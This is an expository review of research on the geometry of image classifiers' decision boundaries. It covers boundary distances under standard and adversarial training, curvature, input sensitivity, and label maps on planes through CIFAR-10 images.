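Each entry in the table is evidently the share of the 100 chosen images that kept their label, multiplied by the network's ordinary accuracy on the full test set. Dividing the last two figures by that accuracy gives 0.02 and 0.88, and the other entries also come out as whole numbers of images in a hundred. So the search found a boundary within a distance of 0.25 for 98 of the 100 images with the standard network, and for 12 with the adversarially trained one. The same division for the other lengths gives the share of the 100 images with no boundary found within each length.

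| Length of change | Standard, nearest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarial, nearest direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The networks' overall accuracies are close but differ by 4.4 points. Paiton and colleagues chose 100 images that both networks classified correctly, yet the two networks' boundaries lay at very different distances from those images. This choice excludes every image that either network misclassified, and the scaled percentages assume that images only one network gets right behave like the rest. A better search could also lower any count in the table, but the counts would have to change drastically to close a gap of 2 against 88.

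The abstract describes boundary distances as falling after adversarial training, but the results consistently show them rising.

### How the distance grows from one direction to the next

The distance to the boundary grows slowly from one direction to the next, as the columns for the tenth direction show. For the standard network, the boundary was within 0.25 of 89 images in the tenth direction, compared with 98 in the nearest. Most of the growth came in the first few directions. The changes to the images became visible at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the standard one.

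In random directions between the 50 axes, the boundary was also close for most images, though for a few it was much farther away. The average distance rose smoothly as the subspace grew. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or the tips of sharp spikes in the boundary. The evidence is a little weaker because Paiton and colleagues counted only crossings inside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, about 40% of the sampled directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one had crossings that counted, and the boundary was probably farther away in the excluded directions.

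With ten classes, at most nine boundary pieces separate an image's class from the others. If all nine were flat and pixel values had no limits, an exact search would find at most nine perpendicular directions, because any direction at right angles to the perpendiculars of all nine pieces runs parallel to every piece and never reaches one. Finding fifty directions with slowly rising distances therefore suggests that the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues measured its curvature separately.

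Paiton and colleagues also recorded which class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They summarised the mix of classes by its entropy, which is zero when every crossing leads to the same class and highest when all nine other classes are equally common. Adversarial training of the ResNet-50 raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. For deer it rose from 1.41 to 1.98 and for cats from 1.56 to 1.97, while for birds and ships it fell. They take this to mean that the classes near an image became less often ones that resemble it in meaning. The effect was smaller in the WideResNet-70s, where entropy rose for six classes and fell for four, which is weak evidence of an increase with only ten images per class.

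The finding on distance held up better. The two standard networks had almost the same distances despite their different architectures and accuracies. The two adversarially trained networks differed more, with the boundary farther from the images in the WideResNet-70, but still by much less than either differed from its standard counterpart. This is the basis for the conclusion that training method matters more than architecture or accuracy, but the evidence comes from only four CIFAR-10 networks from one broad family, each trained with one seed. A vision transformer would be a harder test. Paiton and colleagues repeated the work on MNIST with five seeds per training method and found that the distances varied less between seeds than between images.

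### Why the boundary is closer in some directions

Paiton and colleagues used directions determined by the network. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues had earlier chosen directions in advance, in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), to find out why the boundary is near in some directions and far in others. They concluded that the boundary is close along features that help the network tell the training classes apart, and much farther away in other directions.

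The first test used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where only one direction separated the two classes and the rest contained only random noise. The trained network was 100% accurate. Its median boundary distance was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 within the space of the other 99. The median was 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace that excluded the useful direction.

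In photographs nobody knows beforehand which directions are useful, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes of brightness across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail. They ran DeepFool and let it change only one band of frequencies at a time. They did not restrict pixel values to the valid range, so a very large distance means there is practically no boundary in that direction. On MNIST and ImageNet the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones. On CIFAR-10 the distance was more even across frequencies.

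To test whether this pattern of distances came from the convolutional architecture, the researchers retrained the networks on images with the high and low frequencies swapped. On MNIST and ImageNet the pattern also reversed, though not exactly. Since the architecture was the same, the data must have been responsible for much of the pattern.

In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed features altogether by filtering the fine detail out of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then trained an existing network on the filtered images for a few more passes through the training set. The boundary moved far away from the images in high-frequency directions, but accuracy on ordinary test images only fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. As with the networks of Paiton and colleagues, these two scores are similar but not equal. On filtered images, the network without the extra training was right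 only 27.5% of the time, far less often than the network with it.

The closest match in accuracy is between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the same network after further training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took 100 of the training images, 0.2% of the set, and used DeepFool to push each just across the boundary. They kept the correct labels and trained the network further with the changed images in place of the originals. Accuracy was 90% before and after, but the boundary had moved much farther from those 100 images in the directions in which they had been changed. It had moved far less around 1,000 other images.

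Adversarial training makes such changes to the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, it changes the images almost entirely in the low frequencies, but the boundary moved farthest in the high ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think that small shifts in the training images hide some features from the network, which then stops using them and becomes insensitive to whole sets of directions. They produced a similar effect with artificial data. When one feature was very weak, the network separated the classes by a zigzag pattern in another. When they made the weak feature slightly stronger, the network abruptly switched to a single straight boundary, with 100% accuracy both before and after the switch.

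### How the distance changes during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found that the boundary gets closer to the images in the nearest direction as training continues. One might expect training to push it away, so that similar new images get the same label. The researchers trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used DeepFool to track the average distance after every epoch. In the Fashion-MNIST run they show in detail, they measured 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, and it kept declining when error rates were already low. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary.

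During standard training, accuracy rose while the average distance from an image to the boundary fell. Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations, doubted both, and offered no other. The first was overfitting (learning peculiarities of the training images), but that should make the test error rise, and the error was falling during much of the decline in distance. The second was that the networks were too small to be accurate and also keep the boundary far from the images, but the same architectures kept a much larger distance under adversarial training.

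*Neural Expansion* (2026) appears to contradict them because it reports that distances grow during training, but the change depends on the direction. The paper ranks directions by how strongly a small step along them alters the network's internal summary of the image, and measures the distance along each at which the label changes. In an MNIST network, these distances were fairly even after one epoch. After 50 epochs, they had shrunk along the most sensitive directions and grown along the insensitive ones, and the average had risen from about 7 to 11.5 in the paper's units. The average along random directions also grew. There are far more insensitive directions than sensitive ones, so the average can rise while the boundary gets closer in the few directions that an attacker would use.

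In *Neural Expansion*, the average distance to the boundary correlated with test accuracy at 0.99 from epoch to epoch. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that both rise steadily over ten epochs will correlate strongly. The paper also reports attempts to change the distance directly. Rewarding correct answers on altered training images raised an MNIST network's accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0%, and rewarding wrong answers on them lowered it to 75.2%. But training a network to give wrong answers near its training images would probably lower its accuracy, whatever happened to the distance.

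Mickisch and colleagues found that, within a single network, misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. This held under both standard and adversarial training, and the misclassified images moved even closer as training went on.

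## How the boundary bends and where the network is most sensitive

Two boundaries can be equally far from an image but have very different shapes. One might be almost flat, while the other curves around the image, so that many directions lead out of the class region after a short distance. Paiton and colleagues found fifty nearby crossings for each image, which suggests that the boundary bends but does not measure how much.

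### What curvature measures

Let F be the logit gap between an image's predicted class and a rival class, so that F is positive at the image and zero on the boundary between the two classes. At a point on that boundary, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the surface. A small step of length t from that point, in a unit direction v tangent to the surface, therefore has no first-order effect on F and changes it by only about ½t² v′Hv. Here H is the matrix of F's second derivatives, and v′Hv is the second derivative of F in the direction v.

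To get back to F = 0, one has to move at right angles to the surface by the size of that change divided by the slope ‖∇F‖. This is how far the boundary has bent away from its tangent plane. A circle of radius r bends away from its tangent line by about ½t² × 1/r over the same step, so the quantity that takes the place of 1/r is a natural measure of bending. The curvature in direction v is

κ(v) = −v′Hv / ‖∇F‖,

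where the minus sign is a convention.

For a circle of radius r centered at the origin, let F = r² − x² − y², which is zero on the circle. At the point (r, 0), the gradient is (−2r, 0), with length 2r, and the direction along the circle is v = (0, 1). H has −2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so v′Hv = −2 and the curvature is 2/(2r) = 1/r. A circle of radius 4 has a curvature of 0.25 everywhere, and a straight line has zero curvature. Rescaling every logit by the same factor leaves the curvature unchanged, as it does the one-step distance estimate.

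A surface's curvature at a point depends on the direction. A cylinder of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5 around its circumference and zero along its length. These two values are its principal curvatures. The first principal direction is the one with the greatest curvature, the second has the greatest curvature among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. A boundary in CIFAR-10's image space has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Their average is the mean curvature, which can be tiny even where the boundary bends sharply in some directions. If ten principal curvatures are 5 and all the others are zero, the mean is 0.016.

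The sign of the curvature shows which way the boundary bends. In the circle example, the image is inside, where F is positive, and the boundary wraps around it with a curvature of +1/r. If the circle instead encloses the rival class and the image is outside, then F = x² + y² − r², the boundary bulges towards the image, and the curvature is −1/r.

Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward" towards the image, which could mean that it wraps around the image or that it bulges towards it. They must mean the first, because they also state that, at the boundary point nearest to an image, curvature can be positive only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.25 away and the boundary wraps around the image with a radius of 0.2. The boundary points slightly to either side would then be closer than 0.25,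 contradicting the assumption that the nearest point is 0.25 away. So the curvature there can be at most 1/0.25 = 4. Negative curvature has no such limit, because a boundary that bulges towards the image recedes from it on both sides, however sharp the bulge.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions. It was clearly curved in a few, and these curvatures tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bulged towards the image. The paper's text and one of its tables are inconsistent about the sign, but the formula in its algorithm implies this reading. Some of the bias towards negative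 curvature may come from the choice of points, because only positive curvature is limited in size at a nearest boundary point.

The boundary curved in largely the same directions from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues extracted 200 common directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary near new images was much more curved in at least the leading ones than in random directions. The first few looked like small patches of stripes. Noise confined to these 200 directions changed far more labels than equally strong noise outside them. Adversarial changes also lay largely within the space spanned by these directions. The part inside it had 64% of the full length for LeNet and 60% for Network in Network, compared with 25% for random noise, as expected by chance.

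This bias can be used to detect adversarial examples. An adversarial example that has only just crossed the boundary is on the other side of the same patch of surface, so where the boundary bulges towards the original image, it curves around the altered one. For LeNet, the sign of the mean curvature correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of altered ones. A version for ImageNet networks also worked well, but it became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues made the alterations larger.

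A few shared directions with strong *positive* curvature seem to explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change the label of most images they are added to. If the boundary wraps tightly around many images in the same direction, one step in that direction moves all of them across it. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved this for boundaries with such a shape and then tested it on LeNet. They found the positively curved directions from 100 images and drew random patterns from the space these directions span. The patterns changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. The average curvature can still be negative, because a few strongly positive directions have little effect on an average over 3,071. The leading directions were also similar in LeNet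 and Network in Network, so networks with different architectures share at least part of the curvature.

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found that moving images along a positively curved direction pushed them into a particular class, moving them along a negatively curved one pushed them out of it, and moving them along flat directions had little effect. They also found that networks classify ordinary images using the same directions in which they are vulnerable, so suppressing the response to those directions reduces accuracy. Curvature and accuracy are therefore related, but an accuracy score does not reveal the curvature.

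### A corrected formula and the effect of adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier papers miscalculated curvature. They tested the published formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. One of these papers, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), found that some principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. Its formula had an average error of 1 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1, where every curvature is 10.

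That error would hardly matter in an image space with 3,072 dimensions, because it adds only one surplus zero. A sphere in ten dimensions, for example, has nine principal curvatures, but the formula returns ten numbers. Nine are correct, and the tenth, which belongs to the direction that points off the surface, is zero instead of 10. A variant in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis makes a more serious error by omitting a division by the gradient's length when it removes the off-surface direction. On a sphere where the correct value was 0.1, the variant's average error was about 150,000.

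Fawzi and colleagues give the correct formula for a single direction but print the same faulty projection in their matrix. Their results may still be correct if their code did the division, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers may have computed the right values in their own setting. The corrected method avoids the problem by writing one coordinate of the boundary as a function of the others, which gives exactly one curvature for each dimension of the surface.

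Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature in ResNet-50s with standard and adversarial training. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 images, they used the ten directions in which the boundary was nearest. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the standard network, the mean curvature tended to be negative, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues. Paiton's group also compared the curvature within different subspaces of the image space. The boundary curved much more in the subspaces spanned by the directions in which it was nearest than in random subspaces.

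Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so near the images than on the stretches of boundary between test images. The effect was weaker in random subspaces. A check on the larger WideResNet-70s gave similar profiles but covered only ten images, with eight directions each. As in the distance comparison, the standard and adversarially trained networks differed in accuracy.

Earlier evidence for the flattening comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They fine-tuned normally trained ResNet-18s for a few epochs on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and cross-sections of the boundary became visibly flatter. Their numerical measurements, however, concern the training loss around 100 test images. The curvature of the loss is the rate at which its slope changes on the way to the boundary, and it can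 bring the boundary closer to the image. Suppose the loss has to rise by 2 before the label changes, and its slope at the image is 8. If the slope stays constant, the boundary is 0.25 away. If the slope grows by 64 per unit of distance, the boundary is only about 0.155 away.

To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a direct penalty on the curvature of the loss. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under an attack that reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Lower curvature therefore seems to account for much of the robustness gained from adversarial training. However, the penalty also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

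### Networks with piecewise flat boundaries

The curvature formula requires second derivatives, but a ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. As Jetley and colleagues point out, the boundary's curvature is zero on each piece and undefined at the creases.

Paiton and colleagues avoided this by training networks with ELU units, which replace the sharp corner of a ReLU with a smooth curve. The change makes the decision boundary smooth instead of faceted, but it had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. Their curvature results therefore describe ELU networks. The boundaries of ReLU networks may well bend in a similar way on a larger scale, but that remains to be measured.

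Earlier researchers mostly kept ReLU units and compared the gradients at two points a small distance h apart. This measures bending at the scale of h, so the result depends on h. If two flat pieces meet at an angle of 10 degrees (0.175 radians), the measured curvature across the crease is about 1.75 when h is 0.1 and 0.175 when h is 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider measuring at this scale an advantage, since very local variation is irrelevant to an attack. But curvatures from two studies are not directly comparable if the studies used different values of h.

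Other measures suit flat pieces better. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) derives the angle between neighbouring pieces from the network's weights. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) counts the pieces, and its opening example compares a boundary of 491 pieces with one of 254. The count ignores the angles between pieces, so a nearly flat boundary with many shallow creases can have a higher count than one with a few sharp corners.

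### Sensitivity inside the network

Curvature describes only the boundary. Researchers also study sensitivity, the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change to a given input before it reaches a chosen layer. It is the largest singular value of the matrix of that layer's first derivatives with respect to the input. Researchers often take the logarithm of this value, divide it by the number of layers, and call the result the finite-time maximum Lyapunov exponent, a term from the study of chaotic systems. Taking the logarithm and dividing does not change which inputs are more sensitive than others.

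A network's sensitivity can peak at the boundary, where the output has to change from one class to the other. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, studied networks that separated two classes of points in a plane. In narrow, deep networks, high sensitivity formed a ridge along the boundary. The ridge faded as the layers became wider, although accuracy was at least 98% throughout. In a narrow MNIST network with 98.88% accuracy, errors were more common among images with high sensitivity. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) also reports ridges along the boundary, in networks that transform their input continuously instead of in separate layers.

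In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) worked out when a network's sensitivity should peak on its decision boundary. Their simplest case has two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with the same spread. The best possible boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two centres. Let r be the signed distance from this boundary, positive on the second class's side, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by the variance of each cloud. The probability of the second class is then 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), which changes fastest at r = 0, so sensitivity peaks on the boundary.

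The sensitivity of the logit, which is computed one step before the probability, may have no peak. Cross-entropy training makes the logit equal to the logarithm of the odds, which is αr in this model and has the same slope everywhere. If training instead minimises the squared difference between the logit and a target of −1 or +1, the ideal logit is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary. With centres 2 apart and a variance of 1, α is 2 and the sensitivities are as follows.

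| Distance from the boundary | Probability | Logit, squared error | Logit, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2.00 |

The boundary is the same in every column. Two classifiers can therefore give every input the same label, and so have the same accuracy on any test set, even though only one is more sensitive at the boundary than anywhere else.

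With three classes, the sensitivity of the probabilities can be lowest on the boundary. Panahi and colleagues place the class centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle. At a point on the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability a, and the third has 1 − 2a. If a is above about 0.379, sensitivity is highest on the boundary and falls on either side. If a is between one third and 0.379, as it is near the junction of all three regions, sensitivity is lowest on the boundary and rises on either side. A rough explanation is that probabilities change fastest when one class is close to 50%, and moving away from a near three-way tie brings one class closer to 50%. In both cases, the direction of greatest stretching is at right angles to the boundary.

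Small trained networks matched these predictions closely. A two-class network with 83.67% accuracy (the best possible on the same test points was 83.69%) had an average peak sensitivity of 0.507, close to the theoretical 0.5. A three-class network had the predicted dip at a = 0.35 and peak at a = 0.40. Photographs do not form round Gaussian clouds, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to image classifiers. Still, the theory shows that a ridge of high sensitivity does not always mark the boundary.

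Sensitivity is even less closely tied to the boundary in the hidden layers. Panahi and colleagues give a counterexample with two hidden units, whose values are tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)). The logit equals the first unit, so the boundary is at x₁ = 0 and removing the second unit would not change any label. The stretching that affects the logit falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.42 at x₁ = 1. Between the same points, the total stretching in the hidden layer rises from 1.01 to 2.04, because the second unit changes quickly near x₁ = 1.

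### The same accuracy with different sensitivity

Panahi and colleagues then trained a network to remove this kind of irrelevant stretching. They used the two-moons dataset, an artificial set of points in a plane forming two interlocking crescents, with 10,000 points for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The network had four hidden layers of four units and labelled 96.96% of the test points correctly after 500 epochs of cross-entropy training. They then trained two copies of it for another 1,000 epochs, one with cross-entropy alone and the other with three added penalties.

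The first penalty applied where the stretching that affects the logit did not decrease with distance from the boundary. This penalty stayed at zero throughout the recorded fine-tuning, so only the other two had an effect. One discouraged stretching that does not affect the logit. The other discouraged changes to the original network's logits, which helped to keep the boundary in place.

Panahi and colleagues checked, in both copies of the network, whether the hidden layer was more sensitive at each of 4,813 test points than at the nearest point on the boundary. This was true of 924 points (19.2%) in the copy trained with cross-entropy alone and 6 points (0.12%) in the copy trained with the penalties. Their accuracies were 96.94% and 96.96%, a difference of one test point in 5,000.

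This is an unusually clean example of networks with equal accuracy but different geometry. The copies started from the same weights and had the same data, learning rate and number of further epochs, so the added penalties are the only planned difference between them. The comparison also avoids the accuracy gaps of several points that complicate the work on adversarial training. However, the copies differ in how they stretch their inputs, and the boundary itself may hardly have moved. The penalties also targeted the same quantity that the researchers then measured. The experiment therefore shows that networks with equal accuracy can differ in this way, but it used a very small network with two-dimensional inputs and does not show how common such differences are among image classifiers.

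Panahi and colleagues also report that the second copy is more robust, citing a rise in the median estimated distance to the boundary from 0.95 to 2.18. This estimate divides the logit by its local slope, like the one-step estimate that DeepFool refines. The penalties made the slope decrease faster with distance from the boundary, which raises the estimate even if the boundary doesn't move. The true distances probably did not double, since the logits were held close to their original values and accuracy barely changed. A search for the nearest point with a different label would show how much of the gain is real.

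## Mapping class regions on planes through images

Boundary distance and curvature describe the surroundings of one image at a time. To compare whole classifiers, researchers can fix a set of inputs, record the label each network gives each input, and compare the resulting maps. The simplest map covers a straight line between two images.

### Labels along a line between two images

The points on the line between images x₁ and x₂ are (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.3, the point is a blend of 70% of the first image and 30% of the second, like a double exposure. The network labels many points along the line, and each change of label marks a boundary crossing. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) used an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change to space the points so that the output is practically linear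 between neighbouring points.

Their small network separated ships from planes in CIFAR-10 with 84.05% accuracy, using 200 wavelet coefficients (a compressed description of the image) as input instead of pixels. Most lines between images crossed the decision boundary only once. Lines with several crossings were more common between test images than between training images. Among correctly classified test ships, 89% of the connecting lines stayed entirely in the ship region, and every ship had such a line to at least 220 others.

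Yousefzadeh and O'Leary infer that the ship region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains a point from which the straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. These counts do not establish that such a point exists. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also drew lines between pairs of points on the boundary. If the boundary were flat, the two classes would have equal scores along the whole line. In the examples they plot, the scores differ substantially along the line, so this boundary bends too.

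The share of a line that keeps its label can also serve as a score. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) computes this score at each layer of a network. It takes two inputs that the network puts in the same class, places ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations at that layer, and counts how many of the ten the network also puts in that class.

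### From a line to a plane

Three images that do not lie on one line define a plane, and a map of the labels a classifier assigns across that plane is called a slice. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) used slices in a four-step procedure to measure how similar two networks are.

1. Pick three images x₁, x₂ and x₃, and compute the differences v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁.
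2. Subtract from v₂ the part that points along v₁. The remainder, w, is at right angles to v₁.
3. Build a grid of new images x₁ + a·v₁ + b·w, with a and b running from −0.1 to 1.1. (The range of a is wider if the third image would otherwise fall outside.)
4. Label each grid image with the network and colour its position by class.

Every image on the grid is a weighted sum of the three originals, with weights that add up to 1. The image is a blend inside the triangle whose corners are the originals, where all three weights are positive, but outside it at least one weight is negative. If the three images are equally far apart, the corner at a = b = 1.1 is 110% of the third image plus 55% of the second minus 65% of the first. The triangle covers only about 35% of the rectangle, so most of a slice consists of images that are not blends of the originals.

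### Why the planes pass through photographs

Planes through random points in pixel space would be easier to justify statistically, but maps of them are nearly blank. Somepalli and colleagues prove a lemma that helps explain this. If a network's output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, it is close to one constant value for almost all images made of random pixels. The proof starts from the half of pixel space where the output is at or below its median. In thousands of dimensions, almost every point is close to any set that fills half the space, so the output at almost every point is at most slightly above the median. The same argument from the other half shows that it is at most slightly below.

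For example, CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. If a network's class probability can go from 0 to 1 only over at least a fifth of the pixel space's longest diagonal, then at least 99% of random-pixel images have a probability within 0.1 of the median. Trained networks' probabilities change far more steeply. The standard ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues had a boundary within 0.25 of nearly every image they tested. If its confidence in one of those images is 95%, the probability must drop to 50% or less over that distance, and the lemma guarantees nothing at that rate of change.

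Somepalli and colleagues cut planes through images of random pixels and through photographs with shuffled pixels, and found large uniform areas with few boundaries. Their DenseNet (a convolutional network) classified all the random-pixel images as birds, while their vision transformer classified them as frogs or automobiles. Two networks can therefore assign different labels across nearly all of pixel space because of a difference that never affects a photograph. To avoid this, the researchers chose planes through real images, encouraged by the success of mixup, which trains networks on blends of two images.

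### How often reruns agree on a slice

The reproducibility score is the share of points on a slice that two networks label the same, averaged over many slices. Somepalli and colleagues used 500 slices of 2,500 points each. They liken the score to "intersection over union", a common measure of overlap, but their formula gives a different number. If two networks agree on 2,000 of 2,500 points, the score is 80%. Intersection over union would be 67%, because it divides the 2,000 shared pairs of point and label by the 3,000 distinct pairs.

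The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares agreement on slices with agreement on ordinary test images and on altered ones (flipped, cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured). The table shows the results for three architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 three times with different seeds. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, like a vision transformer, but has no attention layers.

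| Network | Accuracy | Agreement on test images | Agreement on altered images | Agreement on slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 95.96% | 84.02% | 83.74% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 86.94% | 78.44% | 75.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 82.55% | 69.89% | 66.51% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that differ only in their training seeds disagree on about 4% of the test images but on 16% of the slice points. This is the study's best evidence that networks can differ in ways that accuracy does not measure. ResNet-18 reruns also disagree on 16% of recognisable photographs that were rotated or blurred (the column for altered images), so the higher disagreement is not limited to unnatural inputs like the slice points. Accuracy on the altered images was presumably lower too, so a test set that included them would have revealed part of the problem.

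Networks with similar boundaries can still disagree on 16% of points. Suppose one network switches from frog to bird 42% of the way along the line between a frog photograph and a bird photograph, and another switches at 58%. They disagree on 16% of the line, although both classify the two photographs correctly and neither has a boundary near either photograph on that line. Unrelated networks can also have an agreement score well above zero, because two networks that each gave a third of a slice to each of the same three classes would agree on about a third of the points by chance.

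The three architectures rank differently by accuracy than by agreement. The vision transformer is 6.5 percentage points less accurate than MLP-Mixer, but the share of the slice on which its reruns agree is 8.6 points larger. Each of its reruns mislabels 24.5% of the test images, but two of them disagree on only 13%, so they share many of their mistakes. For ResNet-18 and MLP-Mixer, disagreement on test images is close to the error rate, as in Jordan's experiments.

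### What changes the map

Somepalli and colleagues also varied the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. SGD moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight. SAM is an addition to SGD that guides training towards weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the reproducibility score between reruns.

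| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.04 / 79.81 | 95.30 / 83.74 | 95.68 / 87.22 |
| VGG-19 | 92.87 / 81.19 | 93.13 / 80.92 | 93.90 / 84.21 |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.22 / 67.80 | 82.04 / 66.51 | 82.18 / 68.06 |
| Vision transformer | 70.89 / 69.55 | 75.49 / 75.13 | 74.72 / 75.19 |

SAM has the highest reproducibility in every row, though its lead over SGD is only 0.06 points for the vision transformer. The effect is clearest for ResNet-18, where SAM raised accuracy by 0.4 points and reproducibility by 3.5 points. For MLP-Mixer, the three optimisers gave almost the same accuracy, and their reproducibility scores were also within 1.6 points of each other. The choice of optimiser can therefore change the boundary's reproducibility without changing accuracy much, but by a few points at most.

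Wider networks were more reproducible. A WideResNet with 30 times the usual number of filters had a reproducibility score of 86.61%, compared with 83.74% for ResNet-18. Skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, made little difference to the shape of the regions. The maps for VGG-19, which has none, looked much like those for ResNet-18 and DenseNet, both of which have them.

The largest differences were between families of architectures. Somepalli and colleagues compared five training runs of each network and found that all the convolutional networks had similar maps. Those of the vision transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network (in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous one) differed substantially from the convolutional networks' maps and from one another. On one slice, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently had an automobile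 region that no convolutional network had. The fully connected network's regions were more broken up than the others'.

Distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher", also transfers some of the teacher's decision boundary. For almost every pairing, the student's slices matched the teacher's better than did the slices of a network that started from the same weights as the student but was trained in the ordinary way.

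Mixup had a more ambiguous effect. ResNet-18s trained with and without it agreed on 77.4% of points, a difference Somepalli and colleagues describe as slight. But ordinary ResNet-18 reruns agree on 83.7%, so mixup seems to change the map more than a new seed does. Vision transformers trained with and without mixup agreed on 80.8% of points. It is hard to explain why this is higher than the 75.1% agreement between ordinary reruns of the same model.

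In Somepalli and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 classifies 9,530 of the 10,000 test images correctly and the vision transformer 7,549, so the two must disagree on at least 1,981 images, or about 20%. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that they make similar predictions on test data, though the paper also concludes that their boundaries are dramatically different. Because their accuracies differ, the comparison is no evidence that networks with equal accuracy have different boundaries. It would be much better to compare the transformer and the ResNet of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 accuracies are 0.05 points apart.

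### Fragmentation and label noise

The fragmentation score is the average number of separate single-label patches on a slice. A slice with one cat patch, one dog patch and two frog patches that do not touch contributes 4 to the average. The score does not depend on patch size, so a speck counts as much as a patch that fills half the slice.

Somepalli and colleagues used this method to study double descent, in which test error first falls as a network grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit its training images. To produce a clear peak, they gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, which stayed the same in every run. They trained ResNet-18s for 4,000 epochs at width settings from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard network, and tested them on correctly labelled images.

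On one slice shown in the paper, the network at width 4, where test error had its first minimum, fitted only one of the three training images. At width 10, near the peak in test error, it fitted all three, but the slice had broken into many small patches. By width 20 the regions were smoother again. Averaged over 1,000 slices, fragmentation also peaked sharply near width 10. The patches also differed between runs. The reproducibility score was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped near the threshold, whether the runs differed in initial weights or in the random sampling of the training data.

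In this experiment, the boundary was most fragmented where the test error peaked. Without label noise, fragmentation still peaked slightly near width 7 and reproducibility still dipped, but the effect was too weak to produce a second rise in the test error, so accuracy alone would not have shown it.

To fit an automobile labelled as a truck, a network must put at least a small truck region around it. But wide networks fit nearly all the wrong labels with far fewer patches than networks of width 10, so most of the patches at width 10 cannot be necessary for fitting them. Somepalli and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions. From width 10 upwards, this distance grew, even around mislabelled images, while the test error fell. Since the wrong regions grew as accuracy improved, they were probably not the main cause of the peak.

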